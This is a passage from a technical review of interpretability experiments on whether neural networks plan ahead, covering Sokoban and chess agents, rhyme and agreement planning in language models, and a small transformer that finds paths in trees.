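| Forgotten puzzles (Sandmann and colleagues) | A unique best line and the training search | The same weaker network, control cuts and random steering vectors |

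The chess experiments require a known best move, unlike the Sokoban experiments, in which the experimenter supplies a new plan and watches whether the agent carries it out. If a chess position had two equally good moves, a patch could switch Leela from one to the other without damaging its look-ahead, and the log odds of the move labelled correct would still fall. The evidence from Leela therefore comes from forced tactical lines and is hard to extend to quieter positions where several moves are reasonable.

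## Interventions on planned words in language models

Text has no board and usually no single best continuation, so an experimenter needs another way to predict what an edit should do. Rhyme provides one, because the first line of a couplet sets the sound that should end the second line but leaves the words before it open. An experimenter can change the rhyme inside the model, then check whether the second line ends differently and whether its earlier words change to suit the new ending.

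### Tracing a rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the couplet about the carrot. When the model always picks its most probable token, it writes "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected to find that the model was improvising.

Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the parts of the model that process each position separately. It has 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time, and people can often label a feature by reading the texts that activate it. The researchers substituted this network for the original parts to create a *replacement model*. For each prompt, they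 drew a graph of how much each active feature contributed to other features and to the output.

The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break, where features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", before the model had written any of the second line. The word features are not specific to planning. A similar feature for "green", found in another poem, is active wherever that word appears, even misspelled.

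Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions on Haiku itself. They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added "green", trying the edit at one token at a time. It changed the final word only when applied at the line break. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the earlier word "like", through features for comparisons. When they suppressed only "rabbit", Haiku wrote "a powerful habit" instead. Both words rhyme with "grab it", so this edit changed the planned word without changing the rhyme. Nainani and colleagues later used this example to motivate their own test.

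The researchers injected either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, and the next line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. One first line ended in "gentle light", and Haiku normally followed it with a line ending in "peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Other lines were less natural, such as one about a bot "who tried to be helpful and green". The 70% counts only final words, so it does not measure how well the rest of the line leads up to them.

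The replacement model reproduces the original activations imperfectly, and nobody can interpret the remainder. It also copies the original model's attention patterns without explaining them, which is a serious gap here because information at the line break can reach later words only through attention. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples come from the successes. They found planned-word features in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the transcoder may have lacked the right features or Haiku may not have planned, so the study shows that Haiku plans some rhymes but not how often it does so.

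### The same couplet in Claude Opus 4.6

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, a later and larger model. They trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to turn the description back into an activation. At the line break, the description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit.

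The researchers then edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted both versions back into activations and added the difference, Δ, at the line break:

h′ = h + α ‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖,

where h is the original activation and α sets the strength of the edit. With a large enough α, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, however, and some of the lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter most at a different layer, may extend over several tokens, or may be lost in part when the description becomes an activation again.

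The steering result is better evidence than the descriptions, which sometimes include false details. It shows that a newer model, Opus 4.6, also represents a planned ending at the line break. But it covers only one couplet, so it doesn't show whether Opus 4.6 plans more often or further ahead than Haiku.

### Steering with an average difference

Training a cross-layer transcoder takes days of computation even for a modest model. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, used a much simpler method on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. To steer a couplet from an "-ick" rhyme to an "-ain" rhyme, for example, they calculated

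v = 1.5 × (mean activation for "-ain" lines − mean activation for "-ick" lines),

using 85 first lines for each sound. They then added v to the activations at a single token of a new first line, either its last word or the line break. For each model and pair of rhymes, they used the layer and position that worked best.

In almost every model, steered couplets ended in the new rhyme about as often as unsteered couplets ended in the correct one. The effect was substantially weaker only in the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which rhymed poorly even without steering.

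To test whether the earlier words in the second line led up to the rhyme, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, so that nothing in the remaining text indicated a rhyme. They then had the model fill in the missing word. In every model, the word it filled in had the original rhyme more often than chance, which they estimated from how often other rhymes appeared. Lines written under steering toward a new rhyme led to that rhyme almost as often as unsteered lines led to the original one.

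The subject of a poem can produce the same result without a plan. A first line about the night is likely to lead to a second line about the night, and "light" or "bright" may then follow. The steered comparison removes most of this effect because steering leaves the first line unchanged. Some may remain, because the average activation for lines ending in "night" and "light" could contain their subject as well as their sound.

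Steering towards a particular word was harder. After a first line ending in "tight", the researchers tried to make the second line end in either "light" or "night". This changed the probability of the target word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. These models may therefore plan a sound before they select a word. In Haiku, however, the switch from "rabbit" to "habit" suggests that the model already represented candidate words at the line break.

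### The last word or the line break

An edit at the last word of the first line is weaker evidence of planning than an edit at the line break. The last word determines the rhyme, so changing its activations may have much the same effect as changing the word itself. If the second line then rhymes differently, this shows only that the model used the first line's rhyme, which it must do to rhyme at all. A successful edit at the line break shows that the model has already carried information forward to that point.

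In Maar and colleagues' experiments, steering at the last word worked in all the models, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui reached a similar result with activation patching. They used pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and supplied the first three words of the second line. As the model processed the "fright" version, they replaced the activations at one position with those from the "fear" version and counted how often the couplet rhymed with "fear". The table shows the results for some of the models, with activations replaced at every layer.

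| Model | Last word replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Among the 14 models, only Gemma 3 27B showed an effect above 7% at the line break. When Ma and Rui replaced one layer at a time in this model, the effect at the last word dropped sharply around layer 30, while the effect at the line break rose to 63% at layer 33. The 63% figure is imprecise because it comes from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples each, and the rates for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. In a separate steering experiment with many more prompts, the same shift appeared in Gemma, but the largest Qwen3 and Llama models showed no effect at the line break.

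Ma and Rui traced the shift to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. At the line break, three of them direct at least 95% of their attention to the last word of the line. Changing only what the five heads carried between those positions produced the other rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% when everything at the line break was replaced. Making the same change to randomly chosen heads had no effect. Replacing the last word's activations with zeros or with activations from an unrelated sentence almost never produced the other rhyme.

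These heads probably carry the sound of the last word rather than a chosen future word, because the information comes straight from the last word and any ending with the right sound passes the test. The test also doesn't check whether the intermediate words lead up to the rhyme. It identifies where the model stores the information that controls the rhyme, but a plan requires more than that information.

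Conversely, a model that relies on the last word of the first line may still plan. It can attend back to "fright" to choose each word of the second line, without storing anything useful at the line break. Gemma 3 27B seems able to use either position. It could no longer rhyme well when Maar and colleagues stopped later tokens from attending to both, but it still rhymed well when they blocked only one. Its lines led up to the rhyme best when both were available.

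Size alone doesn't explain which models use the line break, since Gemma 2 9B does and Llama 3 70B does not. Neither study identifies the difference in design or training that would explain this.

### Articles and verbs that depend on a later word

Agreement between words provides a shorter test with a clear right answer. A model that is going to write "accountant" should write "an" before it, and one that is going to write "1" should write "is". Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on 458 article examples and 360 verb examples.

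All the models chose "a" correctly more than 80% of the time, but only the 14B model did so for "an". The two smallest always wrote "a". For the verbs, models with at least 8 billion parameters were always right, while smaller ones often failed when the answer was "is". The smaller models could still do the arithmetic but did not use the number to choose the verb before it, so they wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

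Hanna and Ameisen then looked for features representing the planned noun just before the article. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely. When the model had failed, multiplying them by five made "an" more likely, even in the 4B and 8B models. Boosting the same number of randomly chosen features did not help. The edits hardly affected "a", which the models probably write by default.

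A feature for "accountant" might directly raise the probability of "an" just because the two words often occur together. To check this, the researchers repeated the edits while holding all other features fixed, so only direct effects remained. These effects were much weaker, so the noun features seem to work mostly through other features, including some for the article.

The results varied by language. In Spanish, the models had few features for the planned noun, and editing them had little effect on the choice between "el" and "la". In Chinese, the noun determines which measure word comes before it, somewhat like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". Swapping the planned-noun features between ten sentences produced the expected measure word in 20% to 52% of cases, and larger models generally had higher success rates.

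Maar and colleagues tested whether steering a model's answer to a question also changes the article before it. For pairs of nouns such as "elephant" and "whale", they averaged the model's activations over 13 questions about each noun and used the difference between the averages to steer the model from one answer to the other. In all 23 models, steering towards a noun that starts with a consonant made "a" more common and "an" less common before the answer. When the question strongly suggested the other noun, however, the models gave the target noun much less often than they normally do for questions about it.

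This result is more positive for small models than Hanna and Ameisen's, partly because the two studies measured different things. Shifting how often a model writes "an" is easier than getting it to write "an" whenever the noun needs it. Maar and colleagues also put two solved examples in the prompt, one with "a" and one with "an".

Such a vector could also change the article or verb without changing the planned answer. In a smaller experiment on Gemma 3 27B, Maar and colleagues used questions such as how many keys remain after four of seven are lost. The answer began "Now there", and they steered the model between "are 3" and "is 1". For this question, steering from 3 to 1 produced "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When they wrote "is" into the prompt instead of steering, the model never answered "1", so the vector must have affected more than the verb.

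Across all the questions, the evidence is weaker. Steering from 3 to 1 changed the verb in 9.4% of cases and the number in 9.0%. Steering from 1 to 3 changed the verb in 52.8% of cases but never changed the number. We would expect this if the vector mostly affected the verb and did not change the planned answer.

### Rhyming at the last moment

Rhyming a couplet requires preparation over a whole line, and Hanna and Ameisen found much less such preparation in Qwen3. The 14B model completed about 60% of their 985 first lines with a rhyme. In the larger models, the second line usually began with little sign of the rhyme. Toward the end of that line, features for "near the end of a line" became active and directed attention back to the end of the first line, which retrieved its sound. Suppressing these features reduced rhyming to below 20% in couplets that all but the smallest model had previously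 rhymed. Boosting them early made the rhyme appear more than two words too soon.

To test for planning, the researchers suppressed the sound features at the end of a couplet's first line and added those from another couplet. The 14B model then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which meets their condition for forward planning.

A test for backward planning compared the second line written under steering with the original second line. The last word of each was removed, and the model completed both lines while being steered towards the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme equally often in both cases. In the 8B and 14B models, steering had changed the intermediate words more than random sampling would, but the changed words did not make the new rhyme more likely.

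This seems to contradict the finding by Maar and colleagues that the wording of lines did lead up to their rhymes. Their test removed the first line, so only the words of the second could suggest the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and the steering, so the model had strong information about the rhyme whichever line it was completing, which could hide a small contribution from the wording. Most likely, these models adjust their wording slightly towards the rhyme earlier in the line but make most of the adjustment at the end.

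A model can also write a good couplet with no detectable planning. Given the line about the carrot, Gemma 2 2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Nainani and colleagues tested every word before "habit" in this line and found no features that met their criteria for planning. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the final position, where the model seemed to combine the required sound with the idea of compulsion in "had to grab it".

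### Planning and improvising in code

Nainani and colleagues also applied their test to Python programs, where a model may need to prepare for a later operation. Testing every feature at every token would take a lot of compute, since 26 layers with about 16,000 features each give over 40 million combinations for a 100-token prompt. They therefore first found a set of 20,000 to 30,000 combinations that could account for most of the model's prediction of the next token. They then kept only those that promoted a later token and tested these in groups.

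The test covered 60 programming problems that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B solved correctly. It classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and was inconclusive for the other 36. The model sometimes planned for one token and improvised the next, even within the same problem.

In the most convincing example, the model had to write code that arranged some digits into the largest possible number. A feature for "sort" was active before the model wrote "digits", the first word of its code, and the model went on to sort the digits. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model began with a different variable, never sorted the digits, and failed the task, so the feature affected both the later operation and the word leading up to it.

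In another, less convincing example, the model needed a formula containing "(n+2)". The earliest feature that the test classified as planning for the "2" was at the word "find" in the instruction, which comes before the name of the number to compute. Attention uses only the current and earlier tokens, so the model had no way to determine at that point which formula it would need. The feature may still have influenced the program, but it could not have been a plan for this formula when it first became active.

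The example shows a weakness in the criteria. Subtracting a useful feature can cause the model to write a different program, which may lack the supposed target even if the model never planned it. Subtracting other features of similar strength from the same positions would show how often this happens.

The base version of the model solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. In the formula task, it had features for both the correct "2" and an incorrect minus sign. Suppressing the minus sign feature led it to the correct formula. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves a model's choice of plan rather than creating the ability to plan. The formula example fits this conclusion, but the planning problems may also have been harder in other ways.

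### Planned words in stories

The evidence is weaker in prose. Hanna and Ameisen took features that promote a specific word before it appears, which they had found in their couplets, and used them to steer models as they continued simple children's stories. For example, boosting the feature for "night" could make a model write that a girl "saw a cat in the night". They checked whether each continuation contained the word, made sense, and had changed the words before it to fit. Larger models did better, but even with the 14B model, only about 10% of continuations met all three conditions.

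They also revisited Dong and colleagues' claim that a model plans which animal to put in a story. Probes could again predict the animal from the activations at the end of the prompt, especially in Llama 3 8B. The researchers then replaced those activations, at every layer, with activations from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The story switched to the other animal less than 10% of the time in every model.

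So the information the probes found there had little effect on the choice. This doesn't rule out a plan elsewhere, because the model could still attend to the rest of the original prompt. But the sentences did not seem to lead up to a particular animal. For example, a "small, curious" creature could have been many animals besides the fox that followed. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* extends steering from single words to events in a story, which is closer to what people usually mean by planning a text.

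The results on scale are less simple than the title of Hanna and Ameisen's paper, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, suggests. Agreement and steering generally improve with size within the Qwen3 family, and control over the final word develops before control over the words leading to it. But a 9B model from one family can use the line break when a 70B model from another does not. The tests of open models stop at 70 billion parameters, so they reveal little about how often the largest current models plan.

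### What the tests share with those on game networks

Activation patching and steering needed little change for language models, and comparisons with random edits also carried over, but other parts of the method had to be replaced. Changing "fright" to "fear" serves the same purpose as moving one piece on a chessboard. The five attention heads in Gemma 3 27B resemble the head in Leela that carries information between the squares of two moves.

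| Part of the experiment | Game networks | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Finding where to intervene | The square itself | A search over tokens and layers, or a trace back from the output |
| Choosing the new plan | A direction for a box, or activations from another chess position | A feature for a word, an average difference, or activations from another prompt |
| Measuring success | The agent's route, or the probability of the best move | The final word, and whether earlier words prepare for it |
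| Excluding simple rules | A weaker chess network | Tests of direct effects, and text with the first line removed |

If researchers intervene at every layer and position and report the one that works best, the effect will look larger than at a location they had chosen in advance. If they find no effect, they may have looked in the wrong place or edited only one of several copies of the planned word.

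The text studies also have no real counterpart to the weaker chess network, which researchers used to remove puzzles that a shallow rule could solve. A small language model could be used similarly, by keeping only couplets whose rhyme it fails to predict from the words just before. If a larger model still prepared for the rhyme on these couplets, simple associations between words would be a less likely explanation.

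The largest difference is that a Sokoban plan is a series of dependent steps, while a planned rhyme is a single goal that many different lines could reach. Each push in Sokoban depends on the ones before it, and after an edit to one square the agent worked out the rest of a long route. The phrases "like a starving" and "a powerful" lead to different words, but neither is a series of moves in which each makes the next possible. The sorting example in code comes closer, because the program has to sort the digits before it can join them correctly, but the test covered only one of these operations. A stronger test would change a distant goal and check whether several dependent steps change with it.

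Edits also last longer in a language model. Researchers often had to repeat an edit to the Sokoban agent to make it last, but a language model can continue to use the edited activations at the line break as it generates later words. A single edit is therefore effective, but its persistence makes it harder to tell whether the model would normally keep to such a plan.

These experiments also do not show a language model rejecting a bad plan. The Sokoban agent usually abandoned poor routes that researchers had imposed on it, whereas Haiku often ended a line with the injected word, "green" or "rabbit", even when it did not rhyme with the line before. This is not evidence that Haiku never compares candidates, because a strong injection may have overpowered any preference for a better ending. Haiku can represent alternatives, since both "rabbit" and "habit" were present at the line break, but this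 does not show that it chooses between them by predicting how each line would turn out.

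## How plans are built and how one is chosen

Researchers need to know how a network builds candidate plans before they can tell whether it compares them. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), first circulated as *Interpreting learned search*, gives the most detailed account of this process, in the Sokoban network DRC(3,3). The researchers had studied the same agent in 2024, and they then worked out a large part of its algorithm from its weights.

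### Path channels

Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels of the network's state and could interpret most of them without a probe. In a "box down" channel, for example, the active squares are those from which the agent will later push a box down. Twenty channels mark box moves, ten mark the agent's steps, and 29 combine several directions. These 59 are the *path channels*. Of the other 37, eight mainly mark the targets, eight represent the agent's next action, and 21 have no clear label.

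The channel labels are approximate. When the researchers predicted each channel's activity from the board and the agent's future moves, their predictions had a 66% correlation with the actual activity for box channels and 51% for agent channels.

A square needs more than one arrow when two boxes cross it in different directions. The network therefore has short-term channels for roughly the next ten steps and long-term channels for steps 10 to 50. Suppose one box will go right from a square and another will later go down from it. The short-term "right" channel is active there and suppresses the short-term "down" channel, while a long-term channel holds the "down" move. Once the first box has moved on, the suppression ends and the "down" move passes into the short-term "down" channel.

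The network derives the agent's steps from the box plan. Agent channels copy the box routes, shifted by one square to where the agent must stand to push, and add the steps the agent takes to reach the box. Other channels pick out the move at the agent's current square and spread it across the board, where the output layers read it. This is consistent with the earlier finding that, on hard levels, editing the box plan redirects the agent far more often than editing the agent's path.

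### Growing a route from both ends

The weights that process the picture of the board start short path segments at the boxes, the targets and the agent. *Extension kernels*, small grids of weights that a convolution applies around every square, then lengthen the segments. If the "box right" channel is active at a square, the forward kernel activates it one square further right, where the box would be after the push. The backward kernel activates it one square to the left, where the box would have come from. Separate, weaker kernels add turns, so the network tends to extend paths in straight lines first. Extension stops at targets and obstacles.

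The forward kernels encode how a push changes a box's position, so Taufeeque and colleagues regard them as part of a *transition model*, a rule that gives the situation that follows an action. Nobody gave the network this rule or trained it to predict future boards.

Building a route from both ends takes fewer updates than building it from one, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a box has to travel in a straight line through six squares, each of which needs an arrow, and each update adds one arrow at every growing end. Building the route from the box alone takes six updates. Building it from both ends takes three, with arrows appearing on squares 1 and 6, then 2 and 5, then 3 and 4, where the segments meet. For a route of n squares, growth from both ends takes n/2 updates, rounded up, instead of n.

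The real kernels may extend a path by more than one square per tick. Each kernel reaches only one square, but a tick has three layers, and several channels in different layers represent the same direction. In one 20×20 level, the segments had reached seven to ten squares from the box and the target by the first tick of the second game step.

### Pruning dead ends

A growing segment can run into a wall. To remove it, the network uses negative activations, which its update rule allows. In simplified form, the new value of a channel at one square is

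h = o · tanh(μ + i · j),

where μ is a constant and i, j and o are *gates*, numbers that the network computes from the surrounding squares. The gates i and o lie between −1 and 1, and j lies between 0 and 1. The formula leaves out most of the LSTM's separate memory store, called the cell state. Replacing that store with its average at the start of each step lowered the solve rate by 21%, so the simplification loses something. The same replacement for i, j, o or h left the network unable to solve any level.

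The clearest example of pruning is in a 20×20 level, where a path grows backward from the target to a junction. The path can continue straight or turn there, and it continues straight because the straight-line kernel is stronger. It meets a wall, turns, and meets a second wall. The o gate is strongly negative at the second wall, which makes the channel negative, and the extension kernels carry the negative value back along the path. The dead end fades, the other direction at the junction becomes active, and the new path joins the one growing from the box. When the researchers forced the values near the wall to be positive, the dead end remained and the planned route went through the wall.

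They repeated this intervention in 512 levels where a plan arrow had lost more than half its strength next to a negative square. Making the negative square positive preserved the arrow in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. Pruning by negative values therefore explains most of the fading in long-term plans but only about half in short-term ones. Short-term arrows can also fade because another direction has suppressed them.

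### Leaving one direction standing

If two routes from a box both work, the network has to settle on one. At each square, the short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other and reinforce themselves, so a small lead grows until only one direction remains. This is called *winner-takes-all*. Long-term channels do not compete this way, so they can store moves for later.

Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes, one going down and then right, the other right and then down. Both routes were active in the network within the first few ticks. The "down" channel reinforces itself slightly more strongly, which broke the tie in favor of the down-first route, and the other disappeared over the next two steps. When they set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active. This is good evidence that mutual inhibition between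 channels selects the route, at least in simple cases.

To trace the mechanism through training, they averaged the weights connecting each direction to itself (a) and to the other directions (b), and computed

(a − b) / (|a| + |b|).

The score rose from about −1 to +1 by 19 million training steps, under 1% of the total. The underlying change was more gradual. The score equals +1 as soon as a is positive and b is negative, however small they are, and the weights kept growing long afterwards. But the basic arrangement was in place early, in the same phase of training in which most of the benefit from thinking steps appeared.

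### How well the account holds up

If the path channels store the plan, erasing their memory should greatly lower the solve rate. The researchers replaced the values in selected channels with those the network computes from the previous board alone, starting from an empty state. The channels could still respond to that board but carried over nothing from earlier steps. Replacing the values in all 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Replacing them in a random set of 37 path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels does not account for the difference.

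The researchers also edited channels according to their labels and checked whether the agent took a different move as intended.

| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next action, spread over the board | 99.7% |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent path channels | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Agent path channels | 53.2% |
| Box directions, with the 2024 probe | 82.5% |
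| Agent directions, with the 2024 probe | 20.7% |

The two highest scores are weak evidence about planning, because editing these channels is almost the same as editing the output. All the figures are best-case scores, so they are higher than the success rate of a single edit. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the channels are a better guide to the causes of behaviour than the probes, which also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The agent scores support this conclusion, but the box scores barely do because their margins of error overlap.

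Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, developed the same types of channel and similar extension kernels. Most also showed the winner-takes-all pattern. The channels in these networks were labelled by an automatic method, whose labels for the original network agreed only moderately with the hand labels (an F1 score of 73.7% for path channels). The replication makes it unlikely that the algorithm is an accident of one training run, but all five networks have the same design and play the same game.

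The account also explains why thinking steps did not help on levels with zigzag lanes larger than 15×15. Taufeeque and colleagues found that activation along a path weakens as the path gets longer. If each new arrow had 90% of the strength of the one before, the strength would fall to 21% after 15 squares and 4% after 30. Extra ticks cannot restore it, but stronger kernels can. Multiplying the weights that maintain the hidden state by 1.2 let the network solve zigzag levels up to 25×25 and a 40×40 version of the dead-end level. The paper's main text gives the factor for the 40×40 level as 1.4, but its appendix shows the plan stuck in a loop at that setting, apparently because stronger kernels also sustain wrong paths.

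The agent sometimes moves one box part of the way, works on another, and then returns to the first. The known mechanisms do not explain when it switches. Moving the agent or slightly changing an obstacle can also change the chosen plan for no evident reason.

### The case against search

Taufeeque and colleagues' definition of search requires a value for each plan, but in 2024 they looked for these values and could not find them. Their probes did predict the network's estimate of future reward, explaining at least 97.7% of its variation when given the whole board. But probes given only board-wide averages did almost as well, probably because the averages reveal how many squares are on the agent's planned path. That number nearly determines the reward, since each step carries a penalty. Probes that read single squares explained 41% to 79% of the variation, and the researchers saw no sign in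 their maps that different plans had different values.

They also found no correlation between thinking steps and the number of positions that A* examined, but this is weak evidence against search. Their A* guided its search by the sum of the distances from each box to its nearest target, and the network may use a different heuristic. A* also examines positions one at a time, while the DRC extends all its path segments together. The DRC's thinking time should therefore depend more on the length of the route than on the number of alternatives, and the levels that needed more thinking did tend to have longer solutions.

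### The case for search

The later study found competing routes active at the same time and a mechanism that selects between them, neither of which had been found in 2024. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the strength of a path channel works as a value. Targets add positive activation and obstacles add negative activation, the kernels carry both along a path, and the network usually chooses the direction with the stronger activation.

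This value differs from the reward used in training. The reward penalises every step, but channel strength doesn't represent a path's length. Short routes usually win, but only because they connect sooner. The researchers showed this in a level with a 13-square route and a 7-square route. They started the network with two squares left to draw on each route. The last part of the longer route was easier for the straight-line kernels to extend, so that route connected with a higher activation and won. When they left three squares to draw on the longer route and two on the shorter, the shorter one won.

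Whether this counts as evaluating an outcome depends on what a value has to represent. Channel strength reflects one predicted outcome, whether a route reaches a target or a wall, but not the total reward. The known mechanisms also treat each box separately. Yet the network can change one box's route to leave room for another, as it did in the corridor levels, so it must combine the box plans in some way that the kernels described so far don't explain. It sometimes fails to combine them, as in one level from the 2024 study where the agent kept putting one box on a target, removing it and putting another box there.

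A search algorithm does not have to score its routes in detail. Breadth-first search, a standard textbook algorithm, extends routes evenly from a starting point and accepts the first one to reach the goal. The DRC clearly searches for box routes in this sense. The 2024 definition is stricter. There is strong evidence that the DRC generates and selects plans, as that definition requires, but the evidence that it evaluates them covers only part of what makes a Sokoban solution good.

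### Is the network a mesa-optimizer?

A *mesa-optimizer*, a term Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a learned system that itself optimises for a goal. The concern is that training selects a system for its results, so its internal goal may differ from the one its developers trained it on. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the DRC shows conclusively that some agents are mesa-optimizers. They identify its planning process as the optimiser and channel strength as its learned value function, which ignores path length and so differs harmlessly from the training reward.

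The group called the network a mesa-optimizer before it had this evidence. *Pacing outside the box* used the term even though the accompanying 2024 paper had found no explicit search. In conference slides for the later work, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues), the researchers are more cautious about value, saying they can identify "sort of a value function".

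The different readings need different evidence.

| Reading | What it requires | Evidence in the DRC |
|---|---|---|
| The network finds routes | Partial routes, a rule for extending them and a way to settle on one | Strong, including interventions on the kernels |
| It searches in the 2024 sense | A value for each plan that reflects its predicted outcome | Partial: strength reflects targets and obstacles, but not length |
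| It is a mesa-optimizer | An internal goal that guides the choice of plan | Depends on whether channel strength counts as representing a goal |

Whether the network's procedure amounts to pursuing a goal is disputed. Its preference for short routes comes from the timing of the extension process and isn't written anywhere as a preference. One could likewise argue that the kernels connect boxes to targets, and that the goal is an observer's description of this. A simpler, maze-solving network from the same research programme raises the same difficulty. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* calls that network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but adds that its range of goals is too limited to reveal much about more capable systems. The DRC handles many more situations, but its goal is always to put boxes on targets.

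A more informative experiment would write a false target into the network's state, on an empty square, and test whether the network plans a route there and abandons a real target to follow it. If it did, that would show that researchers can change the network's goal without changing its planning procedure.

### Two lines of play in Leela

The chess evidence is more informative about the alternatives than about how the network compares them. Cruz looked for puzzles in which Leela gave two first moves a probability of at least 30% each, and gave the second and third moves in each line a probability of at least 70%. One of the lines had to be the best line, and the two could not share important squares. Only 609 of about four million puzzles met these and several further conditions.

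Cruz then patched individual squares with activations from a slightly altered board in which both lines were still playable. Patching the square of the alternative first move made Leela more likely to choose the main one, and patching the square of the main first move made it more likely to choose the alternative. Patching the square of the alternative third move often also favored the main first move. So the probability of a first move can depend on a square that a different line reaches only later. The attention head L12H12 also seemed to carry information within each line but not between the two.

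Leela could produce these results without comparing the lines internally. Its move probabilities must add up to 100%, so lowering one raises the others. Suppose two moves each have a probability of 50%, and a patch reduces one to 40%. The other rises to 60%, and its log odds rise by 0.41, even if the network scored the two moves independently and combined the scores only at the output stage. Scoring moves independently would still be a simple form of search if each move's score depended on where its line led, but the experiment shows only that the score depends on something at the later square.

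The effects were smaller than in puzzles with a single line, and in half or more of the puzzles Leela had a noticeable preference from the start. Cruz concedes that he cannot definitively distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A large stock of patterns could include the squares that matter in both lines. To go further, researchers would need to explain how Leela turns a future position into a score, as the DRC study does for paths and walls.

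### Alternative paths in language models

The comparable evidence in language models is that some represent alternatives, such as the two rhyme candidates in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured this more systematically in their path-finding task. Each prompt contained two correct paths and a decoy, and the three shared no intermediate points. For cases in which the model wrote one of the correct paths, they divided the mutual information between the prompt's activations and the *other* correct path by the mutual information between those activations and the decoy. A ratio above one means that the activations carry more information about the correct path the model didn't write than about the decoy.

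| Path length and training | Ratio | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Four points, next token | 7.60 | 92% |
| Four points, several tokens | 6.29 | 88% |
| Six points, next token | 1.45 | 60% |
| Six points, several tokens | 1.82 | 85% |

The models therefore kept information about a solution they did not write, though much less on longer paths. Training them to predict several tokens at once raised the ratio for long paths and lowered it for short ones.

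Ustaomeroglu and colleagues call this *branch awareness*. It is a weaker property than search, because a model that works backward from the goal will encounter both correct paths whether or not it compares them, and may write whichever it completes first. The researchers did not intervene on the activations, so the information about the second path may have had no influence on the choice. An edit that weakened the first path and made the model write the second would be better evidence of such influence.

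### A transformer with a known algorithm

A small transformer provides an example of planning where the algorithm is known. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, trained it on trees of 16 points, called nodes. The prompt lists the tree's connections in random order, then names a goal and the root, and the model must write the path from root to goal. The model has six layers with one attention head each, and 1.2 million parameters, almost as many as the DRC. It solved 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees.

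The difficulty lies in the first step, because the root may have two branches and only one leads to the goal. Working backward avoids the choice. As *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) explains, each node has a single parent, so the route up from the goal never divides. The transformer learned to use this. For the path A → B → C → G, it works as follows:

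1. The first layer combines the two ends of each connection at one token and copies the goal, G, to the last position.
2. The second layer finds the connection ending in G and copies its starting point, C.
3. The third layer does the same for C and finds B.
4. The fourth layer reaches A, the current node, so the next step must be B.

Each layer after the first can climb one level, so this method covers at most five connections. Brinkmann and colleagues tested it with *causal scrubbing*, which replaces a component's output with its output on another input where, according to the hypothesis, it should represent the same thing. For the head in layer 3, for instance, the two trees had the same node two levels above the goal. The share of performance that survives is

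(L(scrubbed) − L(random)) / (L(model) − L(random)),

where L is the prediction error and "random" means guessing uniformly. Nearly 100% survived for paths of up to five connections.

On longer paths, the model climbs from several nodes at once. It stores the extra pieces of path at tokens it no longer needs, such as commas, and joins pieces that overlap. Disturbing these tokens had no effect when the goal was up to four connections away, almost none at five, and a clear effect beyond that. As a fallback, the model favours children of the current node that have children of their own, which is often right on long paths because long paths have fewer branches.

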